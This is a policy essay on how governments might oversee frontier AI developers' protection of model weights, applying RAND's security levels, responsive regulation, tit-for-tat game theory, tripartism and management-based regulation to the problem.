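# Responsive regulation, co-regulation and the shadow of hierarchy in frontier AI security

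## What has to be secured, and who decides how well?

Frontier AI security is the protection of the most capable artificial intelligence models against theft and tampering. The companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the United States, where most of them have their headquarters, they largely choose their own defences, and the government provides intelligence, testing and advice under voluntary agreements. Scholars of regulation have studied similar arrangements in other industries for decades, and many conclude that firms keep cooperating only while the state can plausibly compel them, an effect they call the shadow of hierarchy. Under a related theory, responsive regulation, regulators should begin with persuasion and turn to penalties when a firm gives them reason to. Whether these ideas apply to AI depends first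 on what could be stolen and who would be harmed by the theft.

### What a thief gets

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long calculation. Its designers lay out the sequence of steps, called the architecture. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model weights, which are the numbers used at each step, until the model predicts its training data well. The finished weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model.

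Nearly all the expense comes before that point. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. At that price, $78 million would buy nearly 12 trillion words of output. These figures are dated, but they show why theft is attractive. A thief avoids the data gathering and months of computing, and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but RAND's researchers thought an attacker might infer it from the weights, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

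Stealing a model's weights does not reveal all the methods for training the next one. Those methods, the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, are in source code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of them away. Weights are easier to isolate and monitor because they are a single large object.

### Who else loses

When model weights are stolen, the owner loses a trade secret and other people lose the protection of the owner's controls. A developer that sells access over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, look for signs of abuse and close accounts, but none of this works on a copy running on someone else's machines. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, noted that when developers publish weights, users who run private copies are harder to monitor than users of the developer's own service. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and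 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise treats publication as the point at which the developer loses control. Theft also ends the developer's control, but without anyone weighing the risks first. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently; the companies were Meta and Mistral. Both models were weak by 2026 standards, so the leaks are better evidence that a copy can't be recalled than of how much damage it can do.

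On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects digital communications. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reported that an adversary who stole these discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory read large amounts of sensitive data that it had already collected. Most of the people whose data was exposed would never have dealt with the company that lost the secret.

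Economists call a cost like this, which falls on people outside the transaction, an externality. A developer has good commercial reasons to guard its weights, but if it counts only its own losses, it will spend less on security than the public would like. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Faisal quotes from the *Financial Times*, thinks the laboratories' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about risk, and that the law should require more of them. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". The main objection to compulsion is the burden it would impose. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study,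 that strict requirements could slow innovation, shut out small firms and weaken the United States against its competitors.

### How much security is enough

People need a common measure to discuss how much security is enough, and they usually use the five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker the defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Plain example |
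|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist who tries stock hacking tools on whatever sites turn up |
| SL2 | Professionals after an easy target | A skilled hacker who sends the same password-stealing email to hundreds of companies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A resentful employee who already has a login |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A foreign intelligence service for which the developer is one of a hundred targets that year |
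| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same service, with this theft among its handful of priorities |

No level guarantees protection. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" most attacks of the given kind, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

To build the scale, the researchers interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 routes to the weights, among them unpatched software, bribery and armed break-in, and asked which kinds of attacker could manage each. They assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could use the route it blocks. Every level includes the measures of those below it, and the requirements rise steeply. At SL3 a company cuts the number of people who can access the weights and makes the rest work through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds hardware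 that caps how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defence. At SL5 the weights, except those in production use, sit on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community, so a developer probably cannot reach SL5 on its own, however willing it is.

The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND described the lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not a compliance standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, has since begun to turn the top level into detailed requirements.

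Attackers' tools have also advanced since 2024. In December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks, to break into several US government agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). SL4 and SL5 are meant for attackers of this kind. If such tools spread to criminal groups, defences that qualified as SL3 in 2024 may no longer qualify.

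Developers do not announce their security level, according to the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, who guessed that most had about finished SL2 and were moving to SL3. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the rating's precision, but the company's own account is not much more favourable. Faisal relates that in a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic called its security not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It classed sophisticated insiders and state attackers with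 novel exploits as "out of scope" for its present safeguards, and added that no frontier developer met the bar. Security has probably improved since 2024, but neither developers nor their critics seem to think that the weights are safe from a capable state.

### Four ways to govern security

The decision about whether a firm's security is good enough could be left to the firm, taken away from it, or made through some arrangement in between.

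In self-regulation, at the loose end, firms or their associations write and apply the rules. For example, Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a council that writes the data security standard for businesses that handle card payments, and the card companies enforce it through contracts.

In co-regulation, public authorities and firms share the work of making or applying rules within a legal framework. For example, power companies help draft cybersecurity standards for the North American grid, and vote on them, through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. In the United States, the standards become binding on the companies if a federal commission approves them.

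Under meta-regulation, the firm designs its own security and the regulator oversees how well it does so. A US programme for chemical plants worked this way from 2007 until Congress let it lapse in 2023. Plants holding dangerous chemicals wrote their own plans to protect against terrorist attacks. The Department of Homeland Security judged each plan against broad performance standards, and could not reject one merely because it lacked a particular measure, such as a fence or camera.

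A direct mandate leaves the firm the least discretion, because the state prescribes the protection and checks that it is in place. For instance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a nuclear power plant to have at least ten armed responders and stages mock attacks to test the defence.

Real schemes mix these types (nuclear operators write security plans too), and the order of the two middle ones depends on how much the regulator demands in each. The line still helps show what a government gives up at either end. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, interviewed experts and then rated four options for AI. They expected government-enforced standards to achieve high security but burden industry heavily, and self-regulation with voluntary government help to achieve low security with almost no burden. They placed making security a condition of federal contracts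 in the middle, and certification by an industry body somewhat below that. These ratings are informed judgements, since nobody has tested the four options side by side on AI companies. The researchers say the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks the models will become.

American oversight of frontier AI security is relatively loose. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, whereas the Pentagon stations its own inspectors in weapons contractors' factories. Executive Order 14409 is a presidential directive, not an act of Congress. The European Union has gone further. Developers sign its Code of Practice voluntarily, but the code rests on a binding statute, the AI Act.

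### What the partnerships consist of

The American government and the developers nevertheless cooperate a good deal, most formally through testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, and the Trump administration later renegotiated them to fit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and testing can take place in classified settings. The evaluators mainly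 examine what a model can do. NIST's announcement describes no inspection of how a developer guards its weights, and the intended changes are "voluntary product improvements".

Governments also supply threat information. Private briefings leave little public record, but in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a public warning in which they accused six China-based firms of large-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The technique, distillation, trains a model on another model's outputs, without access to its weights (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The warning is useful partly because it covers four developers, each of which sees only the traffic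 to its own service.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, also agreed in 2025 to exchange information with each other about threats and vulnerabilities. Mitch and colleagues suggest opening government penetration testing (staged break-ins that look for weaknesses) and personnel vetting to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have already been hiring from US intelligence to counter state espionage, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

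These partnerships depend on both sides continuing to want them. There is a reasonable argument that they will, since the developer does not want its model stolen, the government does not want a rival state to have it, and each holds something the other needs. But these interests overlap only in part, and they overlap less at higher security levels. Moving from SL3 to SL4 takes up researchers' time and makes their work less convenient, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Partnerships limited to briefings and tests require little of that sacrifice. The central question is whether they would last, and come to require more, without a mandate.

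## When should a regulator persuade, and when should it punish?

Long before large AI models existed, inspectors of mines, factories and nursing homes had to decide what to do about careless firms. They could explain the problem and trust the manager to fix it, or they could go to court. By the 1980s, most regulators believed that persuasion works, while most academics who studied them believed that companies obey the law only under threat of tough penalties. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and Braithwaite, a criminologist who had spent years interviewing executives and following inspectors on their rounds, thought it more useful to ask when to do each (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). Under their approach, called responsive regulation, the regulator starts with persuasion, punishes firms that don't respond, and must return to persuasion once they reform.

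### What makes firms comply

Responsive regulation assumes that motives are mixed. Some companies comply only when it is profitable, most comply most of the time because it is the law, and the same manager can be greedy one month and conscientious the next. Some of the nursing homes in Braithwaite's fieldwork set a minimum standard of care and pursued profit once they had met it. Many church and charitable homes gave the best care they could until the money ran out. He watched one administrator for three days and found her caring, dictatorial and hard-headed about money at different times. An inspector can rarely tell in advance which motive a manager will act on, so the regulator needs a strategy that works reasonably well whatever the motive.

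Punishing first has several drawbacks. Because prosecutions are slow, a punitive mining inspectorate spends more time in court than in mines. Managers who think of themselves as responsible resent being treated with suspicion, and firms share what they learn about fighting back. They look for loopholes, the state adds rules to close them, and inspectors end up checking small visible breaches while larger problems go unnoticed. Ayres and Braithwaite add that detailed rules can't keep up where technology changes quickly, which is at least as true of AI as of the industries they had in mind.

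If a regulator relies on persuasion alone, some firms will exploit it. Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War, reckoned that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if they believed that the government would punish the 5 percent. These figures are one administrator's impressions, but they suggest that much of a penalty's value lies in reassuring willing firms that their competitors won't get away with cheating.

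### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite picture the regulator's options as a pyramid. Severity rises with height, and the area of each layer shows how much of the agency's enforcement happens there. They thought the following version might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes, though not banking. From the bottom up, it runs:

1. **Persuasion.** The inspector explains what is wrong and tries to agree a remedy with the manager. Most cases should end here.
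2. **A warning letter.** The agency puts its complaint on record.
3. **A civil penalty.** The firm pays money but does not get a criminal conviction.
4. **Criminal prosecution.** The firm, or one of its managers, risks a conviction and the publicity that comes with it.
5. **Closure or suspension of the licence.** Income stops for a time.
6. **Permanent loss of the licence.** The firm leaves the business.

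Fines and prosecutions deter people by penalizing disobedience. Closing a business also works on people whom those penalties don't deter, because it stops the conduct. Regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented being told what to do so much that they lost their businesses rather than comply.

The middle rungs matter because a regulator with only one drastic power is weak. Suppose a broadcasting authority can only punish a television station by taking it off the air. The public would not accept that for a minor breach, and the station knows it, so the threat does little to deter it. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such an agency to a country with nuclear weapons and no conventional army. A regulator with a range of sanctions nearly always has a next step it could plausibly take. Rising penalties also discourage stalling. A sensible firm will prolong negotiations if the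 worst outcome is complying later and more cheaply, but it has less reason to do so when each delay brings a heavier sanction and more frequent inspections.

The best-known claim of responsive regulation is that having a severe sanction as a last resort makes early persuasion work. A manager who is thinking of refusing a request considers not only the first fine but where repeated refusals would lead. If they would lead to the loss of the licence, and each step on the way is credible, the firm does best to settle early, and the regulator seldom has to escalate.

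Ayres and Braithwaite also draw on psychology experiments, mostly with children and students, in which conspicuous rewards and punishments weakened people's wish to do something for its own sake. They infer that a regulator should use the mildest measure that works and avoid bringing up the heavier ones. In their example, a taxpayer considers cheating, briefly thinks of trouble with the tax office, and then remembers that he is an honest man. If an auditor opens by accusing him, he stops thinking about honesty and starts thinking about how to win. Ayres and Braithwaite fault OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, for doing the opposite by imposing frequent petty fines with no serious sanction behind them.

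The evidence for the claim about the top of the pyramid was thin in 1992. Braithwaite and a colleague had sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over banks, but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns", but acknowledge that they could not tell from the data whether these agencies got better results than others. An agency may leave its powers unused because the threat of them makes its industry behave well, or because it has become too lenient.

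Firms' beliefs about a regulator may matter more than its actual powers. Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors could bring only trivial fines, so they talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and gave the impression that compliance was inevitable. Such a bluff works only until a company is willing to go to court.

A regulator has to base escalation on each firm's own conduct and be willing to reverse it. If it cracks down on everyone after a scandal, the firms that cooperated gain nothing from having done so. If it keeps punishing a firm that has reformed, the firm gains nothing by reforming, and the regulator looks vindictive. Forgiveness also lets managers go back to thinking of themselves as law-abiding. Ayres and Braithwaite want the regulator to give plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each step up, so that other firms see a severe sanction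 as fair.

### A second pyramid, for whole industries

The sanctions above apply to single firms. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a separate pyramid of regulatory styles for a whole industry. It starts with self-regulation. If the industry abuses that freedom, the state moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, which the state approves and can enforce. The next level is a direct mandate, under which officials decide case by case whether to punish. At the top level, punishment is automatic. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to an army burning the bridges behind it, since the state can no longer back down.

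Each step up the pyramid gives the state more power to compel, but makes regulation more rigid and hostile. The state and industry therefore both have a reason to make the lower levels work, and an industry association may press careless members to improve before their conduct leads to stricter rules for everyone. The American testing agreements with AI developers would sit near the bottom of the pyramid, and the EU's AI Act partway up.

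### The arithmetic of tit-for-tat

The strategy of starting friendly, retaliating and then forgiving comes from game theory, where it is called tit-for-tat. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, applied it to regulators and firms.

He had looked into two pollution cases in California. In one, a company and the local agency worked out a change to the production process that cut emissions by about 100 tons a year and cost the company perhaps $2 million a year. In the other, the two sides fought in court, and the company ended up paying more than $3 million a year for equipment that removed at most 75 tons. Cooperation was better for everyone, yet each side had reason to fear it. The company could mislead a trusting agency about how much it was cleaning up. The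 agency could accept the voluntary improvements and then demand the legally required equipment as well.

The firm and the regulator face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each year the firm either complies in good faith or cuts corners, and the regulator is either flexible or strict. If the firm complies and the regulator is flexible, each gets a payoff of 3. If the firm cuts corners and the regulator is strict, each gets 1. If one side exploits the other's good faith, the exploiter gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they meet only once, the firm does better by cutting corners whatever the regulator does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the regulator likewise does better by being strict. So both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

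If they meet every year, the future can change the calculation. Let *w* be what next year's payoff is worth to the firm today, as a fraction of the same payoff this year. Against a regulator that plays tit-for-tat, three plans are worth comparing:

- Complying every year brings 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*).
- Cutting corners every year brings 5 once and 1 from then on, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).
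- Alternating, so that the firm cheats one year and makes amends the next, brings 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − *w*²).

Complying beats constant cheating once *w* is above one half, but it beats alternating only when 3(1 + *w*) is more than 5, so *w* must be above two thirds. Alternating is harder to deter because each offence brings the firm only one bad year before the regulator cooperates again. Scholz relies on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's result that if neither kind of cheating beats steady cooperation against tit-for-tat, no other plan does. Cooperation therefore holds if the firm values next year at two thirds or more of this year, though at exactly two thirds it is indifferent between complying and alternating. A regulator with the same payoffs must value next year at least as highly.

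| Firm's plan | *w* = 0.64 | *w* = 2/3 | *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply every year | 8.3 | 9 | 15 |
| Cheat every year | 6.8 | 7 | 9 |
| Cheat in alternate years | 8.5 | 9 | 13.9 |

The value of *w* depends on how heavily the firm discounts future money and how likely it thinks another round is. Scholz took 20 percent as a typical cost of capital for an industrial company, which gives a *w* of 0.8, well above the threshold. If the firm also sees a one-in-five chance that the regulator's programme will be gone next year, *w* falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and cheating in alternate years becomes its best plan. Scholz gets the same 0.64 for a regulator that needs two years instead of one to find out what a firm has done.

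A firm with a short horizon is therefore a poor candidate for persuasion. Scholz's example is a company close to bankruptcy, but a company that expects a race with its rivals to be over in two years would reason in much the same way. Cooperation is also harder to sustain with a short-lived regulator. If everyone knows which round is the last, the firm has nothing to lose by cheating in it, and Scholz shows that an expected change for the worse can end cooperation some time before the change arrives. An official who needs quick results may also be tempted to take what a cooperative firm offers and punish it anyway. Developers have some reason to wonder how many rounds there will be when a new administration can renegotiate their agreements, as happened to the first American testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

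The threshold also depends on what the regulator asks for. In another of Scholz's examples, cooperation costs the firm $9,400 and the threshold is 0.67. A $150 increase in that cost raises the threshold to 0.92, which few firms would meet. If the regulator lets cooperative firms save 10 percent by reaching the goal in their own way, the threshold drops to 0.23. A regulator that wants to raise its standards without losing cooperation has to offer more flexibility or make evasion more expensive.

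This part of the model also qualifies the claim about big sticks. A heavier fine does nothing for cooperation if it falls on good and bad firms alike. The incentive to cooperate depends on how much of the penalty a firm can escape by behaving well.

### Why a third party belongs at the table

Cooperation grows best where a regulator deals with a few firms again and again. The 96 Australian agencies offer some support for this, since those that prosecuted less tended to oversee fewer companies in a single industry, send the same inspectors back and recruit inspectors from the industry. The same conditions also favor bribery and capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors, but that breaks up the relationships on which cooperation depends.

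Tripartism is Ayres and Braithwaite's way out. The state gives a public interest group, such as a trade union in a workplace or a consumer association, three things:

- access to all the information that the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate;
- the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the law.

The group can then act against a firm that the regulator has let off, and embarrass the regulator for its leniency. A firm might win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the seat to be contestable, meaning that rival groups, and rival leaders within each group, can compete for it.

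Ayres and Braithwaite admit that their case for tripartism is purely theoretical. Braithwaite has since argued more insistently, in his summary *Responsive regulation*, that without some third party, regulation will be "captured and corrupted by money power". In AI security, the hard part is giving the third party access to information, because the details it would need to judge a developer's defences would also help a thief.

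### What happened when researchers tested it

Much of the original evidence came from nursing homes in Australia and the United States, where Braithwaite and his colleagues interviewed managers and sat in on inspections. They found that inspectors who took a friendly approach learned more, and that on most inspections at least one member of staff gave them a useful tip. Even where the authorities never prosecuted, profit-making homes often agreed to expensive improvements because an inspector had convinced them or because it was the law. This is good evidence that firms have mixed motives. It also casts doubt on the idea that persuasion works only with a threat behind it, since these homes faced almost none. However, Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the fieldwork could not show how common each kind of motive was.

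In later statistical work on Australian nursing homes, Braithwaite and the sociologist Toni Makkai found little evidence that fear of penalties explains compliance. They found that homes tended to improve after inspectors treated the managers as trustworthy, though inspectors may have trusted the managers who were already most willing to improve.

The most direct test of responsive regulation concerned the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Allan Fels, its chairman from 1995 to 2003, used the media aggressively to publicise cases against big companies. Shortly after he left, Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen sent a questionnaire to large Australian businesses, and 999 replied between mid-2004 and mid-2005. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009) examined how firms thought they and the regulator had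 reacted to each other over the course of an investigation. It tested the theory both as tit-for-tat and as restorative justice, which stresses talking with the offender and repairing the harm.

They found little evidence that tit-for-tat was happening. Where it did happen, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour but none that it changed their attitudes. The restorative approach had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. Neither version had all the effects that the theory had led them to expect. The weak result for tit-for-tat is hard to interpret, though, because few of the surveyed firms had experienced it.

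In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) used the same survey to examine what difference the regulator's reputation made. Some businesses saw the ACCC as threatening and others did not. A minority saw it as both strong and fair, the combination Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Seeing it as a threat had some influence on how firms managed compliance, for instance through internal systems. Seeing it as strong and fair had a more positive influence and also improved attitudes. But the firms' resources and management style probably mattered more than their opinion of the regulator. Because the survey measured opinions and compliance at the same time, well-run firms may simply have had better dealings with the ACCC.

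Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied fines on industrial plants and found that a single fine made the regulator more credible to every plant in its area. The other plants responded nearly as strongly as the one that was fined, as one would expect from Bowles's 75 percent, so a regulator can get a lot out of an occasional, visible penalty. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, are more doubtful about raising maximum penalties. They question the assumption that compliance would automatically follow from the sharp increases in cartel sanctions in Australia and other countries.

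Even a regulator with a full set of sanctions may not use them as the theory recommends. Australian company law gives the securities regulator civil penalties that would fit into a pyramid, but Welsh (2009), in *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation*, found a gap between that design and what the regulator did. Braithwaite reads the wider evidence more favourably. His support includes a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime and more than a hundred working papers on tax, many based on qualitative evaluations. The case for mixing persuasion with some visible punishment looks fairly good. There is much less evidence that firms respond to the full sequence of moving up the pyramid and back down, partly because researchers have rarely observed a regulator following it.

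### Objections and replies

Critics often say that the pyramid leaves out most of what a regulator has to deal with. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) build on the pyramid but want regulators to respond to much more than whether a firm has complied. Regulators should also consider how people in the firm think, the institutions around the regulator, how different tools interact, and whether their own programme is working. One of their examples is a British government department that deployed its staff so inflexibly that it could not easily adjust its inspections, a problem that a better ladder of sanctions would not have done much to solve.

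*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) adds the hypothesis that escalation works where the regulator can align the law and the community's sense of right and wrong. Where people think a rule is unjust, a penalty may only harden their resistance.

Braithwaite accepts much of this objection. The 1992 book already described responsiveness as an attitude rather than a programme, and the best strategy as dependent on context and history. He now regards flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid, and *Street-Level Meta-Strategies* (Braithwaite, 2021) describes responsive regulation as moving among strategies instead of picking the best one. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test, since almost any sensible behaviour by a regulator could count as responsive.

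A more damaging problem is that regulators often can't see what firms do. Tit-for-tat assumes that each side learns how the other behaved by the end of a round. Scholz accepts that a firm has every incentive to cheat if the agency never finds out, and that slow discovery weakens cooperation as impatience does. Ayres and Braithwaite would answer that a cooperative style helps the agency find out, because employees confide in inspectors they trust, and that outsiders with access to information can notice what the regulator misses. That works for an unsafe mine or a neglected patient, because somebody on the spot knows about the problem. It would help less if someone copied a file of model weights and nobody in the company knew.

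The sanction at the top of the pyramid may be too drastic to use. Regulators can add milder sanctions below it, but this has limits. If a firm knows that the government will never revoke its licence, the harshest sanction it really faces is the next one down. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, concedes that the theory needs a big stick and that big sticks are expensive, which is a serious difficulty for poor countries. He proposes networked escalation, in which a weak regulator brings in other organisations to add pressure that it could not apply alone.

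Braithwaite has also narrowed the claim that a harsher sanction at the top of the enforcement pyramid always helps. His later paper, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, draws on research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues into resistance to governments. They found that nonviolent movements succeeded about twice as often as armed ones, and that a violent fringe made nonviolent ones less effective. He concludes that the "benign big gun" idea fails as a general theory of how to influence people. Revolutions are very different from licensing, so this doesn't show that the threat of closure fails with companies, but it is a reason not to assume that a harsher top sanction always makes persuasion easier.

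The most important objection to starting with persuasion in AI security is that the first failure can be a catastrophe. Scholz counts it in favour of tit-for-tat that a persistent cheat can exploit the regulator only once. Being exploited once does little harm when the offence is a late tax return, but it may do far too much when the offence leads to a reactor accident or the theft of a dangerous model. Braithwaite replies that starting with persuasion is only a presumption. Regulators can also start strictly and relax later. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who enforced new energy efficiency requirements strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew how firms behaved and whether they were willing to comply.

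A regulator can escalate over a security lapse, such as an unrevoked login or a skipped test, before any theft occurs, while there is still time for warnings and second chances. This depends on inspecting developers' defences in advance and fairly often. Forgiveness has a narrower role than in the nursing homes Braithwaite studied, because improving security after a theft does not recover the stolen weights.

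## Can a government oversee a firm's own security management instead of writing the rules?

An inspector needs a standard, and in a new industry the government often knows too little to write one. It can instead require each firm to set its own standard, and then check how well the firm manages itself. This is meta-regulation, the approach behind the lapsed American programme for chemical plants. If it suits AI, a government could raise developers' security without first becoming as expert as they are.

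### From risk analysis to audit

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's activity into planning, doing the work and producing results. A government can regulate any of these stages. It can prescribe equipment and procedures, or it can limit the harm and let the firm choose how to stay under the limit. It can also require the firm to plan, which they call management-based regulation.

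American meat plants have worked under a rule of this kind since the late 1990s. Here is roughly what it means for a plant that cooks chicken, and what a similar rule might mean for a frontier developer:

1. **Analyse the risks.** The plant lists what could make customers ill, such as salmonella that survives cooking. The developer lists the ways someone could copy its model weights.
2. **Write a plan.** The plant sets a minimum temperature for the cooker. The developer decides who may use the weights and how fast data may leave its servers.
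3. **Follow the plan and keep records.** The plant logs temperatures and throws out undercooked batches. The developer logs each access and looks into anything odd.
4. **Test the system.** The plant checks its thermometers. The developer hires people to try to break in.
5. **Undergo an audit.** An outsider reads the plan and the records and judges whether the system works.

Some laws require firms to write plans but not to carry them out. Massachusetts, for example, has required plants that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less and to have a trained planner certify them. Legislators hoped that managers would choose to act on the plans once they saw the possible savings.

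Meta-regulation is the broader idea, and covers any means by which the state pushes firms to govern themselves well. Since 1991, for example, American sentencing guidelines have allowed a lower fine for a convicted company that had an effective compliance programme. Parker gave the fullest account in *The Open Corporation* (2002), which describes how a company learns to regulate itself in stages. Senior managers commit to dealing with a problem, the company hires specialists who understand it, and the specialists' concerns become part of everyone's ordinary work. A company can get stuck at any stage, for instance by hiring a security chief whom the product teams ignore.

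Parker calls a company "open" when employees, customers and others affected by its decisions can see and contest them. She thinks self-regulation will otherwise serve the company's interests. She also wants regulators to learn from firms' results and revise their own rules. Opening decisions to outsiders is as hard to arrange in AI security as tripartism, because what a company discloses could also help a thief.

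### Does AI security meet the conditions?

Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules where firms differ too much for a single rule to suit them all, where firms understand their risks better than the regulator does, and where the regulator would struggle to measure the harm. Otherwise, the regulator could prescribe the equipment or set a limit.

Frontier developers differ. Google runs its models on chips it designed, in its own data centres, while Anthropic rents much of its computing from other companies. But there are few enough developers that a regulator could get to know each one, so variety is a weaker argument for overseeing firms' own security management than it was for thousands of food-processing plants. The pace of change is a better argument. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update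 models almost weekly and that thresholds written for one way of building them missed the next. He would regulate the firm, including its internal processes, instead of the individual model.

A developer knows its own network better than any official, but the intelligence agencies know more about the foreign services that might attack it. A developer that analyses its risks alone could prepare for the wrong attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses this problem in its own field by defining the attackers that a power plant must be able to repel and leaving each operator to design a defence against them. A government could likewise brief developers on the attackers they face and judge their plans against that briefing.

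The strongest case for meta-regulation in AI security is that harm is hard to measure. Officials can measure the chemicals that leave a factory, but they can't count thefts that nobody has noticed, and a year without a known theft may reflect good defences or good luck. The same difficulty makes it hard to find out whether a firm's planning has achieved anything. The regulator still has to tell a good plan from a bad one, which is hardest at SL4 and SL5, where even RAND's specialists disagreed. A government could write rules for the basics and keep meta-regulation for the higher levels, but auditors would struggle to judge plans at those levels.

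A further problem is that planning can teach a firm about its risks without changing its incentives. Suppose a developer's risk analysis identifies two improvements. Closing old accounts costs $1 million and saves the company $3 million in expected losses. Moving the weights to an isolated network costs $50 million and saves the company $20 million and everyone else $200 million. Even after an honest analysis, a company that counts only its own losses will close the accounts and leave the weights where they are. The planning rule has done some good, but the public still doesn't get the larger benefit.

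### What happened when governments tried it

The best-known test of planning laws is a study of pollution, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007). It followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants, some in the fourteen American states that adopted such laws and some in states that did not. Plants that had to plan cut their releases of toxic chemicals by about 30 percent more than the others did, and were more likely to take steps to avoid creating pollution. This effect is large, given that the laws often did not require plants to carry out their plans.

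The effect lasted about six years, after which Bennear could no longer detect a difference. One likely reason is that the plants found the cheap improvements early and had less to gain from each new round of planning, as in the example above. Six years is a long time in AI, so even a temporary gain of that size could be worth having. But some of the gain may not have been real, because plants reported their own releases, and only if they used more than a certain amount of a chemical. In a later paper on reporting thresholds, Bennear estimated that up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts could come from plants that had dropped below the threshold and stopped reporting.

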